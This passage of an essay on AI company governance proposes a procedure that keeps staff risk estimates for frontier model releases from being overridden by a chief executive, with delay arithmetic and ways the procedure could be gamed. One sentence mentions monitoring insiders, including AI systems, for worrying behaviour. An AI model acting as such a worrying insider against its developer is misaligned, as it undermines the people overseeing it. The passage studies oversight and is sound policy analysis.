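Williams and Freund thought that requiring the board's approval for any model above a set level of capability would be a relatively small burden. They don't mention that this rule would also usually be harder to evade than one based on estimated risk. If a company needs the board's approval only when the estimated risk is above 1%, the chief executive can avoid the board by lowering the estimate to 0.5%. Under the capability rule, the chief executive would have to misstate what the model can do and explain away its test scores.

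The board also needs to hear from someone other than the person asking for approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release, but the company's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations, according to *Update on safety and security practices*. A committee that relied on those briefings alone could approve a release without knowing that the team had estimated a 5% risk.

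Outside reviewers could report directly to the board. Anthropic has partly adopted this idea: its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic also wants reviewers who don't depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and it hopes eventually to have them finish before the board and the LTBT consider the report. Finishing by then would fix the main problem with the current timetable, but Anthropic has not yet committed to it. The company points out that there are no well-established organisations for this work. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

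The European Commission's code asks for independent outside tests of the most capable models, with some exceptions. A company may go without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also bars companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. These are good rules for testing a model, but to catch an override, the evaluators would also have to see the staff's original estimate.

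### One procedure, step by step

The illustrative procedure below, which no company uses, combines several of these ideas. It is applied to the earlier example of a company whose rules forbid releasing a model with more than a 1% chance of causing severe harm, where the team estimates the chance at 5% and the chief executive believes it is 0.5%.

The team writes down its estimate, range and reasons before any senior leader sees them, and files the document with the head of internal audit. The document also states which limit and standard of proof applied when testing began, and lists any tests the team wanted but couldn't run. Team members who disagree with the figure can attach their own statements.

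The chief executive then reads the document and may add a separate estimate of 0.5% with the evidence for it, but can't edit the team's estimate. The team replies in writing. If the evidence passes the likelihood-ratio test described earlier, the team may file a revised estimate, and the original stays in the file. If the team revises its figure to 0.7%, the release complies with the 1% limit, but the outside reviewer still examines both versions because the chief executive might have pressured the team to change its mind.

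If the team stays at 5%, the chief executive can hold the model back, add safeguards and ask for a new estimate, or try to go ahead. To try to go ahead, the chief executive must sign a statement that gives the team's 5% estimate, the 1% limit, and the reasons for wanting to accept the risk anyway. The complete file, including any dissent, goes to the board and the outside reviewer. The reviewer writes directly to the board, which decides whether the company can go ahead.

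| Step | Time needed | Delay to the release |
|---|---|---|
| The team files its estimate | 2 days | 2 days |
| The chief executive adds an estimate and the team replies | 7 days | None, because the outside review has already begun |
| The chief executive signs the acceptance | 1 day | None, for the same reason |
| The outside reviewer examines the file | 30 days | 30 days |
| The board decides | 7 days | 7 days |

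The total delay is 39 days. Anthropic already allows its outside reviewers 30 days, and the other figures are guesses. The total excludes testing, which comes first. Under the European code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, but a careful company would need that time under any procedure.

A release that the team puts below 1% from the start would wait only the first two days. If one release in four needed the full procedure, the average delay would be:

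0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × 2 ≈ 11 days

A delay of 39 days is still more than a third of the usual gap between major releases, which some companies would find hard to accept. They could shorten it by giving the reviewer access during testing. Cutting the board's week would be riskier, because most directors work part-time and few can judge a technical dispute quickly. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's SSC, probably could. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests.

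The board could still approve a 5% risk, and might be wrong to do so. The procedure only ensures that the directors know what they are approving and that the decision is recorded under their names.

### Which overrides it would catch

| Form of override | How well the procedure catches it | What could still get through | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the estimate | Well, because the auditor, the reviewer and the board all have the original | Pressure on the team before it files | A private figure from each evaluator |
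| Moving the threshold | Fairly well, because the file states the limit that applied when testing began | A limit that the company raised before testing, or one too vague to apply | Board approval for any change to the limit |
| Reversing the burden of proof | Fairly well, if the company has written down what the evidence must show | A board that itself asks the team to prove the danger | A rule that doubt counts against release |
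| Shaping the inputs | Poorly, because the file shows only the tests that the team knows it lacked | Hiring, budgets and schedules that weakened the team months earlier | Regular audits of staffing and of the choice of tests |

The procedure would have been most useful in a case like Challenger, where the engineers' advice not to launch never reached the officials in charge. It would have helped less with the Titan submersible, because Stockton Rush's directors seem to have rarely objected. A board's approval is a weak check if the chief executive can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. An honest outside reviewer would at least have a copy of the estimate that the chief executive couldn't alter.

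Better records might expose some of the ways executives influence the information behind risk estimates. Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse its most important development work for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also recommends that, for the most advanced models, the whole industry limit the ability of even chief executives to get around the rules on using AI inside the company. Neither measure is meant to protect risk estimates, but similar records could show who cancelled a test and when. They would be much less useful for showing that a company hired too few evaluators, or chose them for their optimism.

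### How a determined executive could get around it

The procedure's most serious weakness is probably that a chief executive who can't edit the estimate can still appoint people who will produce the one he or she wants. Giving the board control over the risk officer's appointment would help, and so would asking the outside reviewer to write down a rough estimate before reading the team's. If the team estimated 0.5% and the reviewer estimated 4%, the board would have a reason to ask questions. If gaps this large appeared for several models in a row, the auditors could look into how the company chose its evaluators.

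Even under this procedure, a patient chief executive with a friendly board could eventually fill all these jobs with allies. But several people would have to cooperate, including some outside the company with reputations of their own to protect.

Engineers may also lower a risk estimate before anyone asks them to. Under the procedure, an estimate of 1.1% delays the release by 39 days and one of 0.9% delays it by two days, so a team that is unsure has a strong reason to settle on 0.9%. Auditors could check whether estimates cluster just below the limit, but with three or four major releases a year, they might need several years to see a pattern.

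Collecting each evaluator's estimate privately would give an earlier warning. Suppose five evaluators each send the auditor an estimate before they discuss the model, and these are 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%. If the team then files 0.9%, the auditor should ask what happened in the discussion. The drop may have a good explanation, such as an error that one of them noticed. But evaluators will only be candid if they trust the auditor to keep their estimates private, and in a team of five, the chief executive may still guess who wrote 9%.

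The company could also make the consequences increase more gradually as the risk estimate rises. For example, an estimate between 0.5% and 1% might trigger a one-week outside check, so that staying just under the limit would no longer avoid all scrutiny. This would delay some harmless releases, but the team would gain less by understating its estimate.

### Could it make companies too cautious?

Chief executives often object that a company that holds back will lose ground to less careful rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A company could likewise drop this procedure when it became inconvenient.

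The objection is sometimes right, and the board can test it with numbers. Suppose that releasing the model carries a 5% risk of severe harm. If the company holds it back, there is a 30% chance that a careless rival takes its place with a model that adds a 10% risk. The expected risk from holding back is then:

0.30 × 10% = 3%

Holding the model back is still safer on these figures, and would remain so unless the chance of the rival taking over rose above 50%. The chief executive would therefore have to persuade the board that the chance was that high and that the rival's model was twice as dangerous. Companies seldom know that much about each other's unreleased models.

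A 39-day delay is also much less likely than a permanent ban to lose a company the market to a rival. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training in August. OpenAI still released Astra in September 2026. This one case shows that a leading developer can survive a delay, but it doesn't prove that delays do little harm, especially to smaller companies.

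Schuett proposes regulation to address competition between frontier AI developers. He thinks governments will eventually have to impose it, perhaps by requiring internal audit, because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". If every developer in a country had to follow the same procedure, none would lose time to a domestic rival by being careful, but developers in countries without the rule would still have an advantage.

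The opposite worry is that engineers will become too cautious once their estimates have consequences. The procedure gives them no veto, but an estimate above 1% still delays the company by more than a month. Evaluators who dislike a product, or who fear being blamed if something goes wrong, could report 5% when they believe the risk is 0.8%. The chief executive can challenge them with evidence, and the outside reviewer can tell the board that the figure looks too high.

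The company could also keep score. It can't wait for catastrophes to find out whether its evaluators exaggerate, but it can ask them to predict smaller events, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard within a month of release. Suppose the team gives each of 20 independent events a 30% chance. About six should happen. If the team's figures are right, the chance that at most one happens is:

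0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ ≈ 0.8%

A result like that would be good evidence that the team overestimates such risks, and the board could give the team's next warning less weight. If a team often predicted too few failures, its warnings would deserve more weight. The method takes fairly little effort, and the board could apply it equally to a chief executive who thinks the team is too pessimistic and is willing to make the same 20 predictions. But someone who is good at predicting which safeguards will break may still be poor at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and there is hardly any record to check those estimates against.
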